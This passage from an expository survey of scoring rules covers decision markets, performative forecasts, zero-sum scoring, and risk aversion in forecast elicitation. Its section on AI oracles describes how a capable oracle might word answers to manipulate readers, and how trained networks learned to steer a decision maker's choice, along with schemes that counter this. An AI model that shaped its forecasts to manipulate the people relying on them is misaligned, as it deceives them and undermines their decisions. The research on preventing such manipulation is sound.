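A payer must choose between action A and action B, and an expert thinks that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. He asks her for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher reported probability, and pays her the quadratic score for that action's forecast. He can't score the other forecast because he will never learn whether the other action would have succeeded.

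An honest forecast of p scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.75 if he takes A and 0.84 if he takes B, since B's failure is easier to predict. The expert therefore reports 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so he takes B and she scores 0.84 on average. Her false forecast for A doesn't lower her score, because he doesn't take A and nobody checks it. If a perfect forecast earns $100, she gains $9 on average by lying, and his chance of success falls from 50% to 20%.

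A decision rule is how the payer picks an action from the forecasts, such as always taking the action that looks best. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that under this decision rule, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats the possible outcomes alike, can guarantee that the payer takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The curve G from the first section shows why the familiar scores fail. When success and failure count alike, G is lowest at a probability of one half, so an expert earns more from an action that is almost sure to fail than from one with an even chance.

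Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have the same problem. His proposal has one prediction market for each action and cancels the trades on every action not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and a 2/5 chance from wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, cancels the solar trades and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and her correction earns (2/3 − 1/3)² = 0.11 on average under the quadratic score. She therefore steers the company towards the action whose forecast was most wrong, which need not be the more predictable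 action.

### Giving every action some chance

Chen and colleagues repair the incentive by making the choice partly random. The payer gives each action j some probability φⱼ above zero, which may depend on the forecasts, and divides the score for the chosen action by that probability. If sⱼ is the expected score for the forecast of action j once he takes it, the expert's overall expected payment is

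φ₁·(s₁/φ₁) + φ₂·(s₂/φ₂) + … = s₁ + s₂ + …

The probabilities cancel, so her influence over which action he takes no longer affects her expected payment, and she does best to forecast every action honestly. In the running example, the payer might take the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest expert's expected payment is then 0.75 + 0.84 = 1.59. If she reports 0.1 for A instead of 0.5, her expected payment falls by 0.4² = 0.16, the same amount as if he always observed A's result.

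Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters don't need to know how likely each action is to be chosen. They only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the payer will divide the payment by the chosen action's probability.

The payer has to take the worse action, B, one time in ten, which lowers his chance of success from 0.5 to 0.47. He can reduce that loss by taking B less often, but this increases the payments when he takes it. Suppose he takes B one time in a hundred and pays $100 for a perfect forecast before scaling. His chance of success is then 0.497, but if he takes B and it fails, he owes the expert $9,600 for her honest forecast of 0.2. Scoring her improvement on a starting forecast of 0.5 reduces the average bill from $159 to $9, but she owes him $3,900 if he takes B and it succeeds.

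Wang and Pfeiffer remove that debt by having traders buy shares. A share in B's success pays $100 if the payer takes B and B succeeds, and nothing otherwise. It costs the buyer 20 cents whichever action the payer takes. Her expected return is 0.01 × 0.2 × $100, also 20 cents, and she can't lose more than she paid. But she loses it 998 times in 1,000, and only an expected-value maximiser is sure to be indifferent to that.

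The promise to act randomly must also be credible. Hudson doubts that a human decision maker would carry out a sufficiently bad action because a die roll selected it, or know exactly what probability he had given it. A hospital can toss a coin to choose between two accepted treatments, but it can't give one patient in a thousand a drug that is forecast to be lethal. Chen and colleagues prove that, under any scoring rule, a strict incentive for honesty about every action requires that every action have some chance of being chosen, because an expert can say anything about an action that he knows will never be taken.

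A payer can avoid choosing at random if he can observe a relevant proxy whichever action he takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast the proxy. For example, the company might score forecasts of next year's wind and sunshine, but it would then have to work out for itself what the weather implies for profits. Della Penna counts proxies among several interchangeable ways to prevent advice from determining what the payer observes. The forecasters who ranked pandemic policies in the previous section also needed no random choice, because their payment depended on one another's forecasts.

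### Paying for success as well as accuracy

The impossibility result covers only symmetric scoring rules, so a payer who knows which outcome he wants can do better. Suppose he pays the quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the chosen action succeeds. Such a bonus doesn't affect an ordinary forecast, but here it changes which action the expert wants him to take. Her average for an honest forecast becomes

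1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p²,

which rises with p. She expects 1.25 if he takes A and 1.04 if he takes B, so she now wants him to take A and to have an accurate forecast for it.

The bonus must be at least as large as the payment for a perfect forecast. With a bonus of 0.5, an expert expects to earn 0.94 from an action with a 20% chance of success and 1 from an action that is sure to fail, so she would still steer the payer to the second. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a general version, in which the payer adds a suitably scaled strictly proper score to a payment that follows his own utility.

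The payer could also drop the forecasts, ask only for a recommendation, and pay the expert a share of the value that results. Chen and colleagues work out when the payer can get his preferred action this way. He can if he maximises expected value, and more generally if a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent his preferences. The method would fail if he preferred an even chance to certainty of either outcome, as someone awarding a prize to one of two equally deserving people might.

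Neither approach requires the payer to make bad choices or huge payments, but neither gives him a reliable forecast for the actions he rejects, and a recommendation gives him no probabilities at all. He also has to put a value on every outcome in advance, which is easy for profit but hard for a policy with many effects. Hudson adds that some outcomes could change the payer's values or his ability to report honestly what happened. An expert who has her own reasons to care which action he takes would need further compensation. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies this case.

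### Telling which of two decision makers knows more

Voters face a version of this problem when they compare a government with its opposition. They see the results of the government's decisions, but not what the opposition's alternatives would have done. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer could still find out, over many decisions, which of the two is better informed. In the model, one side knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer doesn't know which side that is. Both sides care only about being selected at the end.

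If the government and the opposition each named the option they believed best, the observer might never learn which side was better informed. When the government picks a safe option and the opposition recommends a risky one, the risky option's result stays unknown. Babichenko constructs two cases that produce the same record, one with a better-informed government and one with a better-informed opposition.

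A test can nonetheless identify the better-informed side by having both sides play a game. In one example, there are two options with positive values. Both sides name an option at the same time, and the government's option takes effect. The government's score rises by the resulting value if both sides named the same option and falls by that value if they named different ones. The observer selects the government if its long-run average score is zero or more, and the opposition otherwise.

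Suppose that on each occasion one option is worth 9 and the other 1. A government that knows which is which can take the better option one time in ten. Its average score is then 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the opposition names the better option, and −0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the opposition names the worse one. The government can therefore guarantee a tie, and a tie is enough for it to be selected. If only the opposition can tell the options apart, it names the worse one every time. The government picks the better option by chance half the time and loses 9, and gains 1 the other half, so it averages −4 and the opposition wins.

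The test picks the right side in both cases, but it leads the well-informed government to take the worse option nine times in ten, so the public gets an average of 1.8 when it could have had 9. It also leads the well-informed opposition to recommend the worse option every time.

Babichenko proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for scoring tests, which score each occasion and compare the average with a threshold. With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test that always identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the attainable welfare, the share a government could guarantee by tossing a coin. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss may be smaller in a given setting, and real governments presumably care about something besides the test.

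Oppositions usually choose after seeing the government's choice. When one side can do this, no scoring test can identify the better-informed side in general. The exception is when one option is safe, the other is risky, and the opposition must commit first. The government can then take the risky option whenever it knows the opposition was wrong, and the result goes on record.

Some changes to the model avoid these results. One is for the observer to run the test only on occasions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000, and on the others to reward the government for good results with a slightly higher chance of selection. The public then gets full welfare in the long run, and the observer can make the test's chance of error as small as he likes, but he must be very patient. A more practical change is to ask both sides to forecast the result of whatever the government does,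 and select the side whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. The better-informed side wins, because this comparison uses only results that everyone can see.

### When the forecast changes the event's probability

In the cases discussed so far, forecasts affect outcomes only through the payer's choice. A published forecast can also affect the outcome through other people who read it. Economists and computer scientists call such forecasts performative.

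Let the probability of an event after a report of r be f(r) = 0.2 + 0.5r. One forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is true once people have heard it. This is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected squared error of a report r is

f(r)·(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))·r² = f(r) − 2r·f(r) + r² = 0.2 + 0.1r.

The squared terms cancel, and the remaining expression increases with r. The best report is therefore 0, even though the forecaster knows that the event then has probability 0.2.

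Her expected score is 1 − f(1 − f) − (r − f)², so she loses points when the event is hard to predict and when her report is inaccurate. Moving her report from 0.4 to 0 reduces the first loss from 0.24 to 0.16 and raises the second from 0 to 0.04.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this happens under every strictly proper rule. In terms of the curve G, the expected score of a report r is G(r) + G′(r)·(f(r) − r), and its slope is

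G″(r)·(f(r) − r) + G′(r)·f′(r).

At a self-consistent report, f(r) equals r and the first term vanishes. The slope is then G′(r)·f′(r), which is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or G is flat there. For the quadratic score, G is flat only at 0.5. When the slope is not zero, the forecaster gains by moving away from the self-consistent report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a smooth f is drawn at random, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

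The report's error depends on the forecaster's influence on the outcome. Setting the slope of the expected quadratic score to zero gives f(r) − r = (0.5 − r)·f′(r), so the error is at most half her influence, f′. If f(r) = 0.32 + 0.2r, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.4, but she reports 0.367 and the event then has probability 0.393, a gap that a payer could accept. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random linear influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the report and the resulting probabilities, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

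Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the probability of a run once published. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.1 and reporting 0.9 both earn an expected 0.91, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely. She can do better than either by announcing that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 0.946. Her expected score is then also 0.946, the highest that any report earns.

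In other situations no forecast would come true. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen, so there is no correct forecast for a scoring rule to elicit.

### Changing the score to allow for influence

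With only two outcomes, the payer can make the error as small as he likes by choosing a different G. The error is at most f′ times the ratio of G′ to G″, and for G(p) = e^(kp) that ratio is 1/k. If the forecaster's influence f′ is at most 0.5 and he wants her report to be within 0.01 of the resulting probability, k = 50 is enough. But the cost to her of a small misreport is then proportional to e^(50p). If a misreport costs her one cent near a probability of one half, one of the same size costs about 4,000 times as much, or $40, near 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this cost varies exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

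Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the forecast, r, and the probability it produces, f. For a yes-or-no event, the payer can do this if he sees two independent outcomes, x and y, that follow the same forecast. He charges the forecaster (r − x)(r − y), which averages (r − f)². This no longer rewards her for making the event predictable, and in the running example her only best report is 0.4. The method looks feasible for a medical forecast that covers many similar patients. There is only one bank, however, so the payer cannot see two independent outcomes. In the epidemic, some forecast would make the gap as small as possible, but none would make it zero.

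A forecaster who ignored her own influence would also settle on a self-consistent forecast. If she starts at 0 and keeps replacing her report with the probability it produced, she reports 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. Some training procedures for AI systems work like this. The risk is that the starting forecast can determine the result. In the bank-run example, starting below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and starting above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A paid expert who understands her influence has no reason to ignore it. But in a market where each trader's weight is small, Oesterheld and colleagues find that the equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast.

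*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the event. This approach requires a payer who can carry out the audits.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a scheme for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. In their counterfactual oracle, a random draw hides a small share of the answers from everyone. An automated process waits for the outcome and scores each hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. The other answers earn nothing, and people read them only after the system's episode has ended.

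Since the system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it does best to report the probability of the outcome given that nobody reads it. That probability doesn't depend on the report, so the usual proof applies again. The same scheme could work for human forecasters, using sealed envelopes.

The system then honestly forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If the event in the running example has probability 0.3 when nobody hears a forecast, the system reports 0.3, and once people read this the probability becomes 0.35. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to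 zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. Sometimes people do want to know what would happen without a forecast, such as officials who are deciding whether to impose social distancing and would like to know how many infections to expect without a warning.

The payer also can't use the hidden answers, or replace them by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would anticipate that he might read the second's answer, and would forecast a world in which he had read it. If he hides one answer in a hundred, the system learns from only one question in a hundred, and he has to multiply the scores by 100 to keep the average incentive unchanged. Questions about actions also bring back the earlier problem, because asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if he tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

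### Conditional forecasts and zero-sum scoring

Boeken and colleagues solve the epidemic example by asking for two forecasts, one for each action the officials might take. "Many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide on hearing it. This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the actions it lists. That condition fails in an example from Hudson, in which a professor asks which restaurant he would enjoy most but not which dish. A forecast that he won't enjoy a certain restaurant might lead him to order something cheap there, and so come true.

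Conditional forecasts make a correct answer possible, but the payer still sees only the outcome of the action he takes, so the expert can again understate the prospects of A to make him choose the more predictable B. Hudson proposes hiring two or more experts and paying each her own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero, and an action with a predictable result raises every expert's score equally, so no expert gains by steering the payer towards it.

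The payer also needs a suitable decision rule. Hudson proposes that he believe the most favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. In the example of A and B, the true chances of success are 0.5 and 0.2, and both experts know this. If both report 0.1 for A, the payer takes B and each earns zero. Either expert can gain by reporting the true 0.5 for A instead. The payer then takes A, and she earns (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 at the other's expense. If one expert instead exaggerates B's chance to 0.6, the payer takes B, and the other, who reported 0.2, earns 0.16.

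Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, the payer takes the best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. No other symmetric scheme achieves this. The payer doesn't have to take bad actions at random or assign values to outcomes in advance. If he also wants strict incentives for forecasts of other actions, he needs to randomise only among actions he would be willing to take. He can handle a very large number of actions by repeatedly asking which half contains the best one.

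Hudson also tested zero-sum scoring on neural networks in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to influence the decision maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

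Honest experts with the same information earn nothing on average apart from any flat fee, so the scores don't repay research that both of them have done. A larger weakness is that the theorems assume every expert knows the true probabilities. Real payers hire several experts because they know different things, which gives each expert a reason to steer the payer towards the action she knows most about. Suppose both experts know that B succeeds with probability 0.4. One has also learned that A's chance is only 0.1, while the other still believes it is 0.5, and the payer averages their forecasts. If both are honest, the averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so he takes B and neither expert gains. But if the better-informed expert reports 0 for B, its average falls to 0.2. He then takes A, and she earns 0.16 on average because her forecast for A is more accurate than her rival's. The solar and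 wind example works the same way, with the market's forecast in place of the rival's. Hudson leaves unequal information to future work, although the method also worked in experiments where the two forecasts differed slightly because they came from randomly thinned copies of one network.

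## How risk aversion distorts reports

Even if the payer records the outcome correctly and promptly, and the forecast has no effect on it, the forecaster may misreport if she doesn't value money linearly. Most people show risk aversion, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists usually model such a person as an expected-utility maximiser, who ranks uncertain payments by the average of a utility function of money, u. She is risk-averse if u gets flatter as the amount grows, so that an extra dollar is worth less to her when she already has more.

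### The condition for the best report

With S for the score, as before, she now chooses r to maximise

p·u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − p)·u(S(r, 0)).

Under the quadratic score, a small increase in r raises her payment at the rate 2(1 − r) if the event happens and lowers it at the rate 2r if it does not. Let u′ be the slope of u, which measures what an extra dollar is worth to her. At the best report the expected gain and loss in utility are equal, so

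r/(1 − r) = p·u′(S(r, 1)) / [(1 − p)·u′(S(r, 0))].

This is the weighted-outcome formula from the first section, where the weights come from u′ and depend on r. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) derives the condition for smooth, strictly proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike.

With square-root utility, u(x) = √x, and a belief of 0.75, the condition becomes r/(1 − r) = 3·√(S(r, 0)/S(r, 1)), because the slope of √x is proportional to 1/√x. The solution is r = 0.694. At that report, an extra dollar is worth only 76% as much to the agent if the event happens as if it doesn't, so she reports odds of 2.27 instead of 3.

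| Report | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it does not | Average pay | Sure amount she values equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.438 | 0.813 | 0.795 |
| 0.694 | 0.906 | 0.518 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When a perfect forecast earns $100, a risk-averse forecaster gives up 31 cents of average pay to narrow the gap between the two possible payments, and the exchange is worth 44 cents to her.

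### Why reports move towards one half

A report above one half pays more if the event happens than if it doesn't. A risk-averse forecaster therefore puts less weight on the event than on its absence, and her best report falls below her belief. It stays above one half because both outcomes pay the same there, which makes the weights equal. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that the report lies strictly between one half and the belief, except when the belief is 0, 1 or one half, and that it moves closer to one half as the forecaster becomes more risk-averse. Risk-seeking people err the other way. Winkler and Murphy found in 1970 that they report very sharp distributions, according to Carvalho (2015) in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*.

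The size of the effect depends on how much other money the forecaster considers alongside her score. If the woman with square-root utility thought of her score as an addition to savings of $10,000, she would report 0.7495, and the distortion would be negligible. However, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people were clearly risk-averse even over small gambles, as if they judged each payment by itself. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) cites an experiment by Armantier and Treich in which the quadratic score biased reports towards the middle.

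This bias can mislead researchers who use scoring rules to study beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter paid people by the quadratic score to predict their opponents' moves in a repeated game, and found that beliefs were extreme and volatile. Palfrey and Wang later paid new subjects to predict the same moves, and found that proper rules gave better-calibrated forecasts than a linear payment. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that both results could also mean that people overreact to recent moves and risk aversion hides part of the overreaction. They don't test this, but the reports alone can't rule it out.

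### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, a risk-averse agent reports a probability for each that is proportional to her true belief multiplied by her marginal utility, u′, at the payment for that outcome. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that she therefore still ranks the outcomes in the order of her beliefs, but the ratio between the probabilities she reports for a more likely and a less likely outcome is smaller than the ratio between her true beliefs.

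Compression can push a probability past an equal share. Suppose a forecaster has utility −e^(−x), where x is her logarithmic score. Her reports are proportional to the square roots of her beliefs. If she believes 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, she reports 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, so the first probability moves from below one third to above it.

Her report also depends on how the payer divides up the question. If she thinks three outcomes are equally likely, she reports one third for each when asked about all three, but 0.41 for the first when asked only whether it will happen.

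On yes-or-no questions, a risk-averse forecaster's reports are in the same order as her beliefs, because a higher belief always leads to a higher report. With three outcomes, a payer who treats her reports as her beliefs can get the order wrong. Suppose a new product can be a hit, a modest success or a failure, and the payer earns the same from either kind of success. For one product, the forecaster thinks all three outcomes are equally likely, and she reports that. For a second, she believes their probabilities are 0.67, 0.01 and 0.32, but reports 0.55, 0.07 and 0.38. She thinks the second product is less likely to fail, but the payer picks the first because her reports give it the lower chance of failure.

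### When the payer knows her utility function

If the payer knows the agent's utility function u, he can take a proper score S and pay her u⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose utility is S. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, credit this observation to Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston. Under this payment, her utility equals the score, so an honest report again maximises her expected utility. For square-root utility, he pays the square of the score, which is $87.89 or $19.14 for an honest report of 0.75, instead of $93.75 or $43.75.

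For logarithmic utility, the same method turns the logarithmic score into a payment of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. This is the linear payment from the first section, which leads a risk-neutral forecaster to claim certainty.

Adjusting for the wrong u can be worse than not adjusting at all. If the payer squares the quadratic score for a risk-neutral forecaster who believes the event has probability p, her best report is 3p − 1 when p is between one third and two thirds. Below that range she should report 0, and above it she should report 1, even if she believes the probability is only 0.75.

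The payer can instead leave the payments alone and correct the reports afterwards. If a forecaster with square-root utility reports 0.694, he multiplies her reported odds of 2.27 by √(0.906/0.518) to get odds of 3, which correspond to her belief of 0.75. This is safer than adjusting the payments when he is unsure of her utility function u. If he applies the same correction to a risk-neutral forecaster who believes and reports 0.75, he infers 0.81, which is wrong but much closer than the 1 she would report under the adjusted payments. He can also redo the calculation if he later learns more about her.

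Either way, the payer has to find out the person's utility function, u. Holt (1979) showed that a scoring procedure for probabilities can also induce a risk-averse person to reveal this function, if the payer reverses the roles of probability and utility. Andersen and colleagues instead estimate risk attitudes and subjective probabilities jointly, by maximum likelihood. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that any measure of risk aversion is noisy and can change with a person's mood.

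### Two standard families of utility

Economists often assume constant absolute risk aversion, under which a person's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money she has. Her utility is then u(x) = −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more risk aversion. Under constant relative risk aversion, her attitude stays the same when the gamble and her money grow in proportion. Square-root and logarithmic utility both have this property.

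Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, an earlier version of a paper they published in 2019, give a neat description of the report in the first family. Let G be the curve from the first section, which shows what an honest risk-neutral forecaster earns on average at each belief. A forecaster with constant absolute risk aversion reports the r that minimises

G(r) + (1/θ)·R(r, p),

where R is the relative entropy, a measure of how far r is from p that is zero only when they are equal. Her report is a compromise between her belief and the lowest point of G. For the quadratic and logarithmic scores that point is one half, but a payer could choose a curve with its lowest point elsewhere. If he expects a risk of about 1%, he could put the lowest point there, and risk aversion would then pull reports towards 1%.

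Chambers and colleagues use this description to prove that a payer who knows an upper limit on θ can make misreports as small as he likes by scaling down the payments. Suppose θ is 2 when money is measured in units of $100, so that the forecaster values a 50% chance of $100 at about $28. If she believes the probability is 0.75, she reports 0.64 when a perfect forecast earns $100 under the quadratic score, and 0.73 when it earns $10. But with the $10 payment, misreporting by ten percentage points costs her only ten cents on average, so she has little reason to think carefully.

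Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that scaling the payments doesn't change the report under constant relative risk aversion. The forecaster with square-root utility reports 0.694 whether a perfect forecast earns $1 or $1,000. A flat fee reduces her distortion if she considers it together with the score. Adding $100 to every payment raises her report to 0.72, and adding $1,000 raises it to 0.746. The same fee has no effect under constant absolute risk aversion. A payer who doesn't know which kind of risk aversion the forecaster has can therefore combine a large flat fee with small stakes, although the incentives will then be weak.

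The published version, *Proper scoring rules with general preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019), covers both families. It shows how to recover beliefs from reports and describes a two-step procedure that gets the forecaster to report both her degree of risk aversion and her belief truthfully. It also finds that the quadratic score minimises departures from the truth.

Risk aversion can distort reports about rare events less under the quadratic score than under the logarithmic one. Suitably scaled payments lead a forecaster with constant absolute risk aversion to report 0.68 for a belief of 0.75 under both scores. With the same scaling, she reports a 1% chance of disaster as 2.5% under the quadratic score and 4.3% under the logarithmic one. The first section gave a reason for a payer who cares about rare disasters to prefer the logarithmic score, but risk aversion is a reason against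 it.

### Paying a risk-averse forecaster for research

Liu and Saona show how to construct every proper rule for a forecaster with utility −e^(−θx). They replace each payment s by e^(−θs), whose average she wants to minimise, so the geometry of the first section applies upside down. The payer draws any positive concave curve, one that bulges upwards, and takes the tangent at r. If the tangent has height h at one edge of the graph, the payment for the outcome at that edge is −(1/θ)·log h.

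The paper's main question is which of these rules gives her the most reason to do costly research. The payer knows θ, the belief she starts with and the beliefs that research could lead to, but not what research costs her. He must keep every payment between $0 and $100. He wants the rule that keeps her willing to do the research up to the highest possible cost.

The best curve is an upside-down V with its peak at her starting belief. All reports above that belief earn one pair of payments, and all reports below it earn another. If she starts at 0.5, she receives $100 if her report is on the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If she starts at 0.2 and θ is 2 (per $100), a report above 0.2 pays $100 if the event happens and $52 if it doesn't, while a report below 0.2 pays $100 if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. These payments depend on θ and the starting belief, but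 not on how much the research could reveal.

The best rule gives a much stronger incentive to do research than the quadratic score does. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, research moves the forecaster's belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal chance. A risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to $25 for that research under the best rule, compared with $6.25 under the quadratic score.

Some risk aversion strengthens the incentive to do research. With θ at about 0.7, she would pay up to $26.30 for it, because research raises her chance of winning from one half to three quarters, which also makes the gamble less risky. With θ at 5, she would pay only up to $13.60, because a very risk-averse person puts little value on a gamble that might pay nothing, even when the odds are good.

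The best rule is proper but not strictly proper, so the payer learns only whether research raised or lowered her belief. That is enough if the research has two possible results, because he already knows which belief each one leads to. If it has more, he could bend the two sides of the V slightly, which would make honesty strictly best and weaken the incentive for research only a little. Liu and Saona leave incentives for research under strictly proper rules to future work.

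### When the payer does not know her utility function

A report of 0.694 may come from a risk-neutral forecaster who believes it or from one with square-root utility who believes 0.75. Changing the payments can't solve this problem because, as Schlag and van der Weele explain, the payer observes a single outcome but has two unknowns, the forecaster's belief and her utility function.

No smooth payment rule can make honesty best for every forecaster. If r = p is a forecaster's best report, the expected gain from reporting slightly more must equal the expected loss. Wherever the payments vary with the report, this requires a particular ratio between the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens and its value if it doesn't. The ratio is always 1 for a risk-neutral forecaster, but for a risk-averse one it differs from 1 unless the two payments are equal. One rule can therefore suit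 both only if it pays the same after either outcome, and then each will choose whichever report pays most, whatever she believes. Schlag and van der Weele prove the impossibility without assuming that the rule is smooth, and extend it to reports of the mean of a quantity.

The payer can still find out which outcome she thinks is more likely by letting her choose between $100 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and cares only about her chance of getting it, will bet on the outcome she thinks is more likely. Her utility function doesn't matter because both bets have the same two possible payments.

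This doesn't work for other thresholds. To find out whether a forecaster thinks the probability is above 0.9, the payer might offer her a choice between $10 if the event happens and $90 if it doesn't. A risk-neutral forecaster takes the $10 bet when her belief is above 0.9, but one with square-root utility takes it when her belief is above 0.75, because √90 is only three times √10.

Nicolas Lambert showed in a 2011 working paper that, for broad classes of risk preferences, payments fixed by the report and the outcome can generally elicit only whether an event is more likely than not. Liu and Saona prove a similar result for constant absolute risk aversion. A rule that is proper for every risk-aversion coefficient θ must either make payments that don't depend on the report or pay a higher amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower amount otherwise. The only exception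 is some freedom in the payments for reports of 0 and 1. So even a payer who knows the form of the forecaster's utility function can't elicit an exact probability this way if θ could be any positive number. Lambert also showed that random payments, the subject of the next section, avoid this limit.

A payer who wants only the average belief of a large group may not need to know each member's risk attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller assume that he knows only how risk attitudes are distributed in the group. He works out what belief each report would imply under every possible attitude, then averages these beliefs, weighting each by how common the attitude is. Suppose half the group is risk-neutral and half has square-root utility. A report of 0.694 implies a belief of 0.694 if the member is risk-neutral and 0.75 if the member has square-root utility, so he counts it as 0.722.

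They claim that the average of these numbers approaches the group's true mean belief, but their proof assumes that a report carries no information about the agent's risk attitude. If everyone in this group has a belief of 0.75, the lower reports all come from the risk-averse half, and the estimate converges to 0.752. The error is small here, but it grows as risk attitudes differ more.

### Risk aversion in subsidised prediction markets

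A market scoring rule pays a trader for improving on the current price, so her safe choice is to leave the price unchanged. Risk aversion therefore pulls her report towards the current price instead of towards one half. Suppose the price is 0.9, she believes 0.75, and she treats this as her last trade. With logarithmic scoring and constant absolute risk aversion θ, she moves the price only to 0.84 if θ times the scale of the payments is 1.

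Karimi and Dimitrov, in *On the Road to Making Science of "Art"*, show that if the market organiser doesn't know a trader's risk attitude, the trade reveals only whether the trader's belief is above, below or equal to the current price. The price need not be one half for this to hold, because a risk-averse trader with smooth utility will always accept a small enough bet at favourable odds. The size of the trade depends on both the trader's belief and her risk attitude.

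They also prove that misreports grow with the market's liquidity, which is the amount of trading needed to move the price. The organiser raises liquidity by scaling up the payments, which exposes traders to larger losses. If he cuts the scale to a tenth in the example, the trader moves the price to 0.77, close to her belief of 0.75. But with so little liquidity, small trades move the price a lot. Karimi and Dimitrov therefore propose that the organiser decide the largest misreport he will accept, estimate how risk-averse the most cautious trader could be, and choose the highest liquidity that keeps within both this limit and his budget.

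## Payment in lottery tickets, and how people respond to it

A payer who doesn't know how a forecaster values money can pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize. The score then sets her probability of winning instead of the amount she receives. Suppose the prize is $100, the payer uses the quadratic score, and the forecaster believes an event has probability 0.75. If she reports 0.75, she wins with probability 93.75% if the event happens and 43.75% if it doesn't, which is 81.25% overall. If she reports 0.5, she wins with probability 75% either way. Anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should choose the larger chance.

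The shape of her utility function u doesn't matter, because she can end up with only two amounts of money. If her overall chance of winning is w, her expected utility is

u(0) + w·[u(100) − u(0)].

This rises in a straight line with w, so she does best to make w as large as possible. Under the quadratic score, w is her expected score, which is largest when she reports p. The forecaster with square-root utility reported 0.694 when the payment was in money. With lottery tickets, that report would only lower her chance of winning, from 81.25% to 80.94%.

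Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to the statistician Cedric Smith in 1961. Roth and Malouf first used it in an experiment in 1979, to make people bargain as if they were risk-neutral, and McKelvey and Page applied it to the quadratic score in 1990.

Lottery tickets cost the payer the same on average as money payments, but a risk-averse forecaster values the tickets less. With square-root utility, she values the money payments for an honest report at $79.50 and an 81.25% chance of $100 at $66. If she can refuse the job, the payer may have to offer a larger prize.

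### The binarized scoring rule

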